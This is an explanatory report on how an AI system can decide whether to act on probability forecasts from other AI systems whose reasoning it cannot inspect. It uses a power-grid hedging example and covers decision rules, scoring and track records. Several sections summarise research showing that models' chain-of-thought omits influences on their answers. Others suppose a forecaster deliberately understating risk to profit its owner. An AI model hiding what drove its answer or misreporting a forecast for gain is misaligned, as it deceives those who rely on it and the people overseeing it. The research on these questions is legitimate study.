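# Acting on Forecasts from AI Systems Whose Reasoning Cannot Be Checked

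## The problem and what the receiving system can observe

AI systems often act on predictions they did not make. A trading program buys a probability from another program before it places a bet, and a system that schedules electricity uses an outside estimate of tomorrow's sunshine. The forecaster is the AI system that supplies the probability, and the receiver is the AI system that must act on it and bears the result. The receiver often gets a number, perhaps with a few paragraphs of explanation, and cannot inspect the model, data or reasoning behind it, but it still has to decide how much to rely on the number.

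A probability forecast gives a number from 0% to 100% for an event that will either happen or not. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) writes it as P(Z = 1 | I), where Z equals 1 if the event happens and I is all the information available before the decision. The event needs a clear definition and a date so that everyone can agree afterwards whether it happened. A receiver sees only the resulting number, not the information behind it or the method that turned that information into a probability.

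Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster that assigns an outcome 70%. Across many such forecasts, the outcome should occur roughly 70% of the time. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether a forecaster is calibrated. If an event given 4% happens, the forecaster may still be calibrated, since such events should happen about one time in 25. A forecaster can also be well calibrated and tell the receiver nothing new, for example by repeating the long-run average every day.

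A hedge is an action that costs something now and reduces the loss if the event happens. Insurance is the everyday example.

### A power grid and a 4% forecast

Suppose an AI runs a power grid, and another company's AI forecasts a 4% chance of a shortfall tomorrow, meaning more demand for electricity than supply. The base rate, or long-run frequency, of shortfalls on days like tomorrow is 20%. The grid AI can hedge by buying reserve power, which is generating capacity on standby, for $100,000. The reserve fully prevents the $1,000,000 loss that a shortfall would cause.

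The grid AI should hedge if the chance of a shortfall is 20% but not if it is 4%, because hedging is cheaper on average whenever the chance is above 10%. Both figures can be right, since the 20% is an average over all such days and the forecaster may know something that marks tomorrow as one of the safer ones. A calibrated forecaster can give 4% on only some of these days. If it does so on half of them, its forecasts for the other half must average 36% to bring the overall average to 20%. A 4% forecast is therefore consistent with the base rate, but the grid AI cannot use the base rate to confirm that tomorrow is a 4% day.

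### Two real cases

The closest real parallel is in prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. Olas, a project that builds autonomous AI agents, describes a system in which some agents open markets, others trade in them, and "prediction brokers" sell probabilities. A trading agent picks a market, pays a broker agent for a prediction, and then places its trade, with no person between forecaster and receiver. Olas reports in *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (2026) that the wider system has processed over 13 million transactions, 10 million of them between agents. These are the operator's own figures, and they do not show how many of the transactions were purchases of forecasts.

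Britain's electricity grid uses AI forecasts with stakes like those in the example, but without the secrecy. The non-profit Open Climate Fix announced in *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) that its machine-learning tool, Quartz Solar, had gone live in the control room of the National Energy System Operator (NESO). The tool predicts solar output up to 36 hours ahead, and NESO uses the predictions to help decide how much reserve to buy, according to pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025). At NESO, human engineers make the decision. They can also inspect the forecaster because Open Climate Fix publishes its code, while the grid AI in the example cannot inspect the forecaster it relies on.

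In an earlier British trial, the system receiving the forecasts was also a model. *Dynamic Reserve Setting* (Kalair, 2024) tested the effect of feeding Open Climate Fix's forecasts into the grid operator's prototype machine-learning models, which recommended how much reserve to hold. Single best-guess forecasts brought little gain in most of the models. When the forecasts also included a measure of uncertainty, two of the six models recommended less reserve and kept to the target risk only slightly less well.

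### Why the receiver may be unable to check the reasoning

An audit of the 4% would trace it back to the model that ran, the data it used and the steps it took. The first obstacle is that companies commonly keep a model's weights private. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. Access to them would help a receiver. Sarfati and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of forecasting models. The probes gave much better calibrated estimates of whether a forecast was correct than the confidence stated in the models' answers. A customer who only receives answers over the internet cannot run such a probe.

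Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, their chain of thought, before they answer, and the customer may get this text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) acknowledges that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold the raw version, because competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. The paper also collects signs that the text is becoming less informative even to people who can read it. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and can complete many more tasks with no written reasoning. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, though it called the model's reasoning legible and informative.

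Even when the forecaster sends its reasoning, the text can leave out what influenced the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small language model trained for forecasting. They removed news articles from the model's prompt and compared the forecast and the reasoning with and without them. In 23% of the cases where removing the evidence had a large effect, the forecast changed but the reasoning did not. In the grid example, the explanation for the 4% might focus on mild weather even though the forecast came mainly from an outdated figure for available generation.

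The model much more often disclosed the influence of false evidence that the researchers planted in the prompt, failing to do so only 2.9% of the time. In another test, they forced a larger model of the same family to answer before it had written any reasoning. Its answer and confidence mostly matched what it gave afterwards, which raises doubt about what the reasoning is for, though the reasoning did improve accuracy slightly.

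*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) found omissions across a wider range of models. Young put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models with public weights, first plainly and then with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. In 10,276 runs the model switched to the hinted answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those runs, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Classifying the same texts by a second method gave an overall rate of 82.6%, so the figure depends a good deal on the method used.

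Young also compared the models' reasoning with their final answers. This comparison matters more to a receiving system, which may get only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts and about 28.6% of their answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to measuring faithfulness by counting how often a model mentions a hint. It points out that a model can mention a hint while checking its answer even if the hint didn't influence its reasoning, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. This weakens Young's percentages as a measure of faithfulness, but it has less force against the removal test, where the evidence and the forecast changed but the text did not. Both studies used models well behind the best of late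 2026, so their rates may not apply to a current forecaster, though OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra gives no reason to expect better rates.

The problem is worse in forecasting, because a reader has little to check the text against. In mathematics a reader can check whether each step follows, but *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) notes that a forecast has no "correct" reasoning path of that kind. In its experiments, models had to forecast events as if they had no prior information about them. The models with the most training in extended reasoning produced the cleanest-looking arguments, but their forecasts differed most from those of models that really had no such information. The receiver also cannot wait for the outcome to expose a bad argument, because it has to act first.

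Time is short for other reasons too. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, describe AI agents that transact too fast for direct human oversight, which rules out sending each forecast to an expert. An expert would also be slow, and the grid AI has only until tomorrow. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Close checking also costs money. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), rigorous monitoring of high-stakes tasks can be so expensive that it is cheaper to give the work to a person.

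A receiver that understands less than its forecaster could not fully check the forecaster's reasoning even with unlimited time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the best AI forecasters now score about as well as professional human forecasters. A system that switches generators on and off may be unable to tell a sound argument at that level from a plausible bad one, and if it could, it would have less need to buy the forecast.

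### Four ways the forecast can fail

Suppose the grid AI trusts the forecast of a 4% chance of a shortfall, buys no reserve, and the shortfall happens. This may be bad luck, since a 4% chance should come up about one day in 25. If it isn't bad luck, it could have any of four different causes.

The forecaster may have made an honest error, as every forecaster sometimes does. It may have given its best estimate and been wrong, for example because its weather data missed a cold front or because it is overconfident in general.

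Or the company may have run a cheaper or altered model in place of the one it promised. The forecast then comes from a program with no track record, under the name of a model that has one. A company can also make such a change innocently without the customer noticing. Young measured a 74.8% rate of acknowledged hints for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 39% in an earlier study. More explicit hints and a looser judging standard probably account for part of the gap, but Young could not rule out that the version behind the online service had changed between the studies.

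The forecasters that the grid AI consults may also all share an error. The grid AI might ask three more suppliers and get 4% or 5% from each. These extra answers shouldn't make it more confident if all four suppliers rely on the same faulty list of power stations available tomorrow.

The last possibility is that the forecaster is lying, and reports 4% when its own estimate is higher because someone gains from the false number. For instance, its owner might sell emergency power at high prices during shortfalls, and so profit when the grid goes without reserve.

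### What the grid AI can still observe

When the forecast arrives, the receiver gets the same "4%" message under all four failures. To tell them apart, it needs evidence from outside the message, and four kinds may be available.

| Evidence | What the grid AI would look at | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past outcomes | Earlier forecasts from the same supplier, next to what happened on those days | Honest error that recurs | A change of model since then; a lie on one especially costly day |
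| Other forecasters | Probabilities for tomorrow from other suppliers | An error peculiar to one forecaster | An error common to all of them |
| Evidence about the computation | A cryptographic proof, or a signed statement from secure hardware, about which program ran | A substituted model | Errors and lies that the promised model itself produces |
| The forecaster's interests | Who owns it, how it earns money, what it gains if the grid buys no reserve | A motive to lie | Honest error; interests that the owner conceals |

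How much of this exists depends on the relationship between the receiver and the agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* distinguishes among agents whose abilities the receiver fully knows, agents that have earned its trust over time, and newcomers. A newcomer to the grid has no record there, although it may have one elsewhere.

Some kinds of evidence are more useful in combination. A good record supports tomorrow's 4% forecast only if the model that produced the record is still running, which evidence about the computation can establish. Agreement from a second forecaster is stronger evidence if that forecaster uses different data. Neither combination offers much protection against a forecaster that saves its lie for one expensive day, so the grid AI also has to consider who would profit if it went without reserve.

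The receiving system can also act without answering any of these questions. The reserve costs $100,000, and it prevents the loss whether the 4% came from a missed cold front, a substituted model or a lie.

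## When a forecast justifies paying for a hedge

The grid AI's 10% threshold comes from comparing two average costs. The reserve costs $100,000 whatever happens. Going without it costs p × $1,000,000 on average, where p is the probability of a shortfall. With C for the cost of the hedge and L for the loss it prevents, hedging is cheaper on average when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

The break-even probability is C / L, which is 10% for the grid. The reserve costs $100,000, while going without it costs an average of $40,000 at a 4% chance and $200,000 at a 20% chance.

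Meteorologists know this as the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to Ångström in 1922. L counts only the loss that the hedge prevents. If the reserve prevented only $800,000 of the damage, the break-even probability would rise to 12.5%. L can also include harm that isn't financial. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, include human suffering, though they accept that the calculation works only if someone can put a number on it.

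Under the rule, a probability is more useful to a receiver than a plain yes or no because the chance that justifies a hedge differs between receivers. A hospital that can protect itself for 2% of what a power cut would cost should act on a 4% chance, while the grid AI should not. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared single-value forecasts with ensembles, which are sets of forecasts whose spread gives a probability. One day ahead, the single-value forecasts beat the base rate only for users with break-even probabilities between about 6% and 56%, while the ensembles beat it for users between 1% and 89%.

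Palmer and Richardson measure the value of a forecaster on a scale where 0 means no better than acting on the base rate and 1 means as good as an oracle that is always right. On the base rate alone, the grid AI would buy reserve every day for $100,000. With an oracle, it would buy reserve only before shortfalls, at an average cost of $20,000 a day. The calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance of a shortfall on half of the days and 36% on the other half. The grid AI buys reserve only on the 36% days, so its average daily cost, including shortfall losses, is $70,000. The forecaster saves $30,000 a day out of a possible $80,000, so its value is 0.375.

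### Discounting the forecast for doubt

So far the grid AI has taken the 4% "at face value", the phrase *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) uses for comparing a forecast with C / L without any information about the forecaster's reliability. The grid AI should instead compare C / L with the probability of a shortfall when this forecaster gives a 4% forecast. If shortfalls had followed 12% of the forecaster's earlier 4% forecasts, the grid AI should read "4%" as 12% and buy the reserve.

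A receiver without such a record can still allow for doubt. Let t be the probability that the forecaster is informative, in which case the chance of a shortfall really is 4%. Otherwise the forecast carries no information and only the base rate of 20% holds. The overall chance is then

0.04t + 0.20(1 − t) = 0.20 − 0.16t,

which is above 10% when t is below 0.625. The grid AI should go without reserve only if it is more than 62.5% sure that the forecaster is informative.

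How much the grid AI must trust the forecaster depends on the forecast. It would have to be about 91% sure that the forecaster is reliable before acting on a forecast of 9%, because 9% is so close to the break-even probability. For a forecast of 1%, it would have to be about 53% sure. Even a forecast of 0% would require more than 50%, because the risk is still 20% if the forecaster is useless.

The grid AI should update t on the report itself. Suppose it starts out 75% sure that the forecaster works. A working forecaster reports 4% on half of all days and a broken one reports 4% every day, so a broken one is twice as likely to report 4%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, lowers t from 75% to 60%. The chance of a shortfall is then 10.4%, so the grid AI should buy the reserve, although a t of 75% had seemed high enough to go without it. If a broken forecaster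 always reported the 20% base rate instead, a report of 4% would prove that the forecaster was working.

The calculation also assumes that a worthless report leaves the chance at 20%. This is wrong if the forecaster deliberately understates the risk, because its 4% may be a sign of danger. The grid AI can use past forecasts to help estimate t. If it has no basis for an estimate, it can use a rule that doesn't need one, such as minimax regret.

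### Treating the forecast as data

Splitting forecasters into informative and useless is a shortcut. Decision theorists have developed a fuller method for using an expert's opinion. *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974) presented the first theory of how to do this that was wholly consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. The decision maker expresses what they know about the expert as probabilities, then uses Bayes' rule to update their own opinion in light of the expert's. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) compares the expert to a measuring instrument. The stated probability is a reading, and the receiver has to estimate how often they would see that reading if the event were going to happen and how often if it were not.

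Before the forecast arrives, the odds of a shortfall are 1 to 4, or 20%. The calibrated forecaster described above forecasts a 4% chance of a shortfall before 10% of shortfalls and 60% of safe days. That forecast is six times as likely before a safe day as before a shortfall, so it lowers the odds of a shortfall to 1 to 24, or 4%. A much less informative forecaster could still justify going without reserve. The break-even odds are 1 to 9, so its forecast would only have to be more than 2.25 times as likely before a safe day as before a shortfall.

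The method is demanding because the receiver needs both frequencies for every number the forecaster might report. Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that such judgments are unfamiliar. The judgments are also hard to learn from experience, because even with a forecaster as good as this one, a 4% forecast followed by a shortfall would come up only about once in 50 days.

Allowing for an expert's errors can mean moving further from the base rate than the expert did. In a numerical example from Lindley and colleagues, the receiver starts at 50% and expects the expert to be equally good whether or not the event happens. The receiver should then adjust a stated 67% to 75% and a stated 82% to 92%, because its assumptions imply that this expert's probabilities are too cautious.

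Morris later offered a simpler rule in *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), which multiplies a calibrated expert's probabilities by your own and rescales the results to add up to one. Morris proved this for a continuous quantity, but the same multiplication for a yes-or-no event shows what can go wrong. With 20% from the grid AI and 4% from the forecaster, the answer is about 1%, lower than either. This would be reasonable if the two figures rested on separate evidence, but a competent forecaster has almost certainly used the base rate already, so the rule counts it twice. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects that the rule does not allow for dependence between the two assessments. It argues that calibrating the expert properly requires the receiver to make the difficult judgments that the rule was meant to avoid.

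In some cases the receiver can adopt the forecaster's number. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, defines an expert as someone whose probability you would adopt unchanged. This requires believing that the expert has all of your relevant information and handles it as you would with the right training. If the grid AI has been told that a power station will close for repairs tomorrow and the forecaster hasn't, the grid AI should not adopt the 4%, however good the forecaster's record is. One remedy in DeGroot's paper is to tell the expert everything relevant that you know.

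*Calibration and the Expert Problem* goes further and suggests that calibration can only be usefully defined for a particular decision maker. The grid example supports this, because on the same day a forecaster could be a reliable guide for a receiver that knows only the base rate and a poor guide for one that knows about the power station.

### When a check is worth buying

The grid AI can also pay to learn more before deciding, for example by buying another forecast or an audit. No check can be worth more than perfect information, meaning certain knowledge of whether the shortfall will happen. If the grid AI accepts the 4% and learns nothing more, it buys no reserve, at an average cost of $40,000. With perfect information, it would buy reserve only in the 4% of cases that need it, at an average cost of $4,000, so perfect information is worth $36,000. This limit is very different at other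 probabilities.

| Chance of a shortfall | Best choice without a check | Average cost without a check | Average cost with perfect information | Most that a check can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | No reserve | $40,000 | $4,000 | $36,000 |
| 10% | Either | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| 20% | Buy reserve | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| 36% | Buy reserve | $100,000 | $36,000 | $64,000 |

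Information is worth most at the break-even probability, where the grid AI has least idea which choice is better.

A more realistic check would show only whether the forecaster is informative. Suppose t, the probability that it is, equals 0.7. The chance of a shortfall is then 8.8%, and going without reserve costs $88,000 on average. If the check shows that the forecaster is informative, the grid AI goes without reserve at an average cost of $40,000. If not, it buys the reserve for $100,000. The check lowers the average cost from $88,000 to $58,000, so it is worth up to $30,000. At t = 0.95 the same check is worth only $5,000, because it would rarely change what the grid AI does.

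A check is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose a deeper analysis could only move the estimate to 2% or 8%. Both are below the 10% threshold, so the grid AI would go without reserve either way and should not pay for the analysis, however accurate. It also should not pay for an audit that would finish after the last chance to buy reserve.

### Partial hedges, risk aversion and waiting

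The grid AI might want to buy half of the reserve as a compromise, but in the basic example that is never the best choice. Let h be the share of the reserve that it buys, and suppose each share prevents the same share of the loss. The average cost is then

$1,000,000p + h($100,000 − $1,000,000p).

The grid AI should buy all of the reserve if p is above 10%, because each extra unit then lowers the average cost, and none if p is below 10%, because each extra unit then raises it. In either case, a partial hedge costs more on average than the better of these two options, even if it feels prudent.

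Real losses often grow faster than the gap in supply, because an operator can cut off the least important users first, while a deep shortage reaches hospitals and water pumps. Suppose the loss is $1,000,000 × (1 − h)², so covering half of the gap removes three-quarters of the damage. Some reserve is now worth buying whenever p is above 5%. At the 8.8% chance from the previous example, the best purchase is about 43% of the reserve, for an average total cost of about $72,000. Buying none would cost $88,000 on average, and buying all of it would cost $100,000. At 4%, the grid AI should still buy nothing, but it should now go entirely without reserve only if t is above about 94%.

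Risk aversion also favours hedging. If a $1,000,000 loss would put a company out of business, the company might treat it as a $3,000,000 loss. Its break-even probability would then drop to 3.3%, so it should buy the reserve even if it fully believed the 4% forecast.

*The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) considers a month of daily warnings for an event with a one-in-30 chance each day and a break-even probability of 10%. The user should accept false alarms on 8% of safe days to minimize the average loss, but on 23% to minimize the loss in an unusually bad month. By Stephenson's formula for the warning system, accepting the higher rate raises the share of events caught from about 47% to 75%. Stephenson assumes that days are independent, but notes that they are not in a heatwave or a cold spell, which makes very bad months more likely.

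Waiting can be better than either choice if more information is on the way. Suppose that by this evening the grid AI will be able to predict with certainty whether a shortfall is coming, and that reserve will then cost $150,000. Even at a 20% chance of a shortfall, waiting costs $30,000 on average, compared with $100,000 for buying now. But the reserve may have sold out by then, especially if other buyers get the same news. Waiting is still cheaper on average as long as the reserve has at least a 59% chance of being available.

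### How language models behave as receivers

A receiver built on a large language model (LLM) won't necessarily follow these rules, even if it can state them. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested this with a benchmark that gave seven models 324 scenarios involving partners whose work might fail. Each scenario had three decisions, such as whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or pay for protection. The prompt stated all of the probabilities and costs, so Chu and Huang could calculate the cheapest choice at each point exactly, by adding each action's immediate cost to the average cost of acting as well as possible afterwards.

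One scenario closely resembles the grid problem. A partner's failure at a job would cost 12 units, and a backup that guarantees success costs 3.5, so the backup is worth buying if the chance of failure is above about 29%. If the partner succeeded at a similar job earlier, its chance of failing now is 26.5%, even allowing for a software change in between, so the model should rely on the partner. If the partner failed earlier, the chance is 49% and the model should buy the backup.

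GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, and Qwen3.8 27B did so in 56.5%. The table also shows how often each model bought a test in 32 scenarios where testing was a mistake. The last column covers 15 scenarios where the best opening move cost slightly more at first but gave the model useful information about its partner.

| Model | All three decisions correct | Needless tests (of 32) | Best opening move (of 15) |
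|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |

The needless tests came from scenarios with two partners, one of which might be replaced before the work began. The models bought 108 of these tests, 107 of them on the partner that would stay. This makes some sense because the result would remain valid, but the tests cost more than they saved. In one case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that lowered later costs by 0.046, and 61 of the 108 tests could not have lowered later costs at all. Some models also skipped worthwhile tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of 42 scenarios.

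Hedging can also hide useful information. In one of the 15 scenarios, a model could follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both cost slightly less at first (1.837 against 1.860), but the result would then show only that at least one route had worked. Over all three rounds, reserving both cost more (9.282 against 8.681). The grid AI can avoid this problem on days when it hedges by recording whether demand would have exceeded supply without the reserve.

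Several models responded to evidence in the right direction but bought too much protection. The cheapest choice was the ordinary contract after a partner passed a quality check and a contract that rewarded good performance after the partner failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 instead chose the performance contract after a pass and an even more expensive guarantee after a failure.

Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities of the partner's hidden states, calculated by Bayes' rule, in 24 of the scenarios, which is like telling the grid AI the correct value of t. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Qwen3.8 27B went from 12 fully correct scenarios to 20, mostly because more of its answers were in a valid format. Knowing how reliable a partner is doesn't seem to ensure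 a good decision, so a grid AI built on an LLM would probably do better to run the comparison with C / L in ordinary code. The AI would still have to estimate the probabilities, which the benchmark supplied, so these scores may overstate how well the models would do in practice.

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) studied whether models stop paying for checks once a partner has proved reliable. Four agents each held one part of a password. An agent could spend a coin to check a teammate's part, and was eliminated if it entered a wrong password. If nobody entered a password, the game eliminated an agent at random. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. With a reliable partner, four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60–85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash only went from 6.2 checks a game to 5.7, and 99% of its eliminations were the random ones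 that followed when nobody entered a password. The game penalizes delay by design, so this doesn't show that heavy checking would do as much harm elsewhere.

The models also responded to the spacing of a partner's failures, not only their number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at a partner that had failed twice in a row, but 24% at one whose two failures were far apart, even though one of those failures was more recent.

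In other experiments, models gave too much weight to a peer that disagreed with them. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then showed it an answer supposedly given by another model, along with that model's accuracy. When this advice contradicted Gemma's first answer, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, but it moved by about the right amount when the advice agreed.

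These figures are for cases where the model could not see its first answer. When it could, it changed its answer 13.1% of the time instead of 32.5%, averaged over all kinds of advice. A grid AI with the same tendencies might overreact to a 4% forecast that contradicts its own estimate of 20%, and might react less if its prompt included that estimate.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports tests of 23 models with public weights. A single mistaken peer reversed 11.2% of correct answers on a broad multiple-choice test and 42.5% on short factual questions. Some of the multiple-choice answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. Still, the models switched most often where they could not check an answer themselves, and a person who receives an opaque forecast is in much the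 same position.

Telling a model to stand firm doesn't solve this. Hussain and Nielbo also measured how often models accepted a correct answer from their peers after getting a question wrong. On the multiple-choice test, the strongest published remedy, Reflection, raised the share of correct answers that models kept by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the share of good corrections they accepted by 15.3 points. Reasoning step by step improved both figures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, on the multiple-choice subjects where the models could work out the answer themselves. It didn't improve both figures on the factual questions or on a set of hard science questions. A receiver usually can't work out whether a shortfall is coming, so step-by-step reasoning may not help it either.

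Asking a model how much it trusts another model is a poor way to predict how it will treat that model. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 a psychological questionnaire about trust. They also measured how much the models would invest with a partner and how easily the partner could persuade them. The questionnaire scores had either little relation or a strongly negative one to the trust the models showed in their behaviour. If the grid AI is an LLM, its operator should not set t by asking it how much it trusts the forecaster.

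## Judging a forecaster by its track record

The forecaster's record of past forecasts and outcomes is a better basis for t, the probability that the forecaster is informative. To use the record, the grid AI first has to score each forecast against its outcome.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability r and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

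Brier score = (r − y)².

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 4% forecast of a shortfall scores 0.0016 on a day without a shortfall and 0.9216 on a day with one. A forecaster that always states 50% scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score is −ln(s), where s is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better here too. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a shortfall occurs, a forecast of 0.1% gets a Brier score of 0.998, little worse than the 0.92 for a forecast of 4%. Its logarithmic score is 6.9, more than twice the 3.2 for a forecast of 4%, and a forecast of 0% gets an infinite score. The logarithmic score is better at exposing a forecaster that dismisses rare disasters, but a single miss can dominate the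 average.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating what it believes. For the Brier score, suppose the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports r. Its expected score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = r² − 2qr + q = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report affects only the term (r − q)², which is smallest when r = q. The proof assumes that the forecaster optimizes only its score, so it doesn't cover a forecaster that also gains from what the receiver does.

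By the same formula, if shortfalls follow 12% of the forecaster's 4% forecasts, the error adds (0.12 − 0.04)² = 0.0064 to its average score on those days. The error is enough to change the grid AI's decision, even though it adds so little to the score.

Meteorologists split the average Brier score into three parts. Group the forecasts by the number stated. Let group k contain a share w of all forecasts, with stated probability f and observed frequency o, and let b be the base rate. Then

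average Brier score = Σ w(f − o)² − Σ w(o − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term measures calibration error. The second, resolution, is large when the forecaster separates dangerous days from safe ones. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the events. The table applies the formula to three forecasters, with a base rate of 20%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
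|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 20% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| States 4% or 36%, and is right | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.16 | 0.1344 |
| States 4% or 36%, but the true frequencies are 12% and 28% | 0.0064 | 0.0064 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The overconfident forecaster in the last row has some information, yet it scores the same as one that repeats the base rate. If the grid AI acted on this forecaster's numbers without correcting them, it would pay an average of $110,000 a day, more than the $100,000 it would pay to buy reserve every day. Correcting the forecasts to 12% and 28% wouldn't help the grid AI, since both are above its break-even probability. A receiver with a break-even probability of 20% could use the corrected forecasts.

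### How many forecasts are enough

Suppose the grid AI wants to know which of two forecasters is better, and scores both on the same days. Let d be the true difference between their average scores and s the standard deviation of the daily differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

independent forecasts. With a difference of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.15, n is about 1,760. At one forecast a day, that takes nearly five years. Detecting half the difference takes four times as many forecasts. Days in the same cold spell are not independent either, so the real requirement is higher.

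Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, offers a much shorter record than this. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that the company's forecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.086 over 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. Both scores assume that Mary Peltola won in Alaska, where counting had not finished. Confirming a gap of that size would take almost 800 races, given the standard deviation used above. About three-quarters of the gap came from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where the Democrat won and Good Judgment had given the Democrat a better chance than the market did. A single national swing could explain all three wins.

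The grid AI mainly needs to know whether shortfalls follow the forecaster's 4% forecasts less than 10% of the time, and answering this narrower question takes less data. Suppose it collects 120 such forecasts and accepts the forecaster if at most six shortfalls follow. The forecaster would have about a 4% chance of passing if the true risk on those days were 10%, and about a 79% chance if it were 4%, as stated. Since the forecaster states 4% on half of all days, the test takes about eight months.

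Judging a forecaster on rare disasters is much harder. A system with a 1% chance of failing on each trial would still complete 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time. A clean record of 300 trials therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, this upper bound is about three divided by the number of trials without a failure. If a blackout would cost $1 billion and protection costs $1 million, the break-even probability is 0.1%, and the grid AI would need about 3,000 days without a failure, or more than eight years, to show that the risk is lower than that. Even then, the record would not rule out a forecaster that behaves well until the stakes are high.

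### How AI forecasters compare with people

ForecastBench is a public benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms, and the other half are about published data series such as share prices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI.

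The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the hypothesis is true, so these results give little reason to reject equality. They don't establish it either, because a small or noisy sample can produce high p-values even when accuracy differs. The institute also cautions that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024.

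The human forecasters and the newest models have answered none of the same questions, so the benchmark adjusts each score for question difficulty, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains. The post put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead, about a year of AI progress, and projected parity for November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

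Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the comparison. The company sells human forecasts that compete with AI forecasts, but its criticisms are specific enough to check. It argues that the superforecasters mostly worked alone in 2024 and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them in teams. It also says that some of the supposedly hard questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered with little more than a good database.

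Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has professionals and bots answer the same new questions, so it doesn't have to compare the bots with an old human baseline. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. The bot team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where 0 is a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better. A year earlier, the bots had scored −20.03. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to have larger margins on the questions where they did better.

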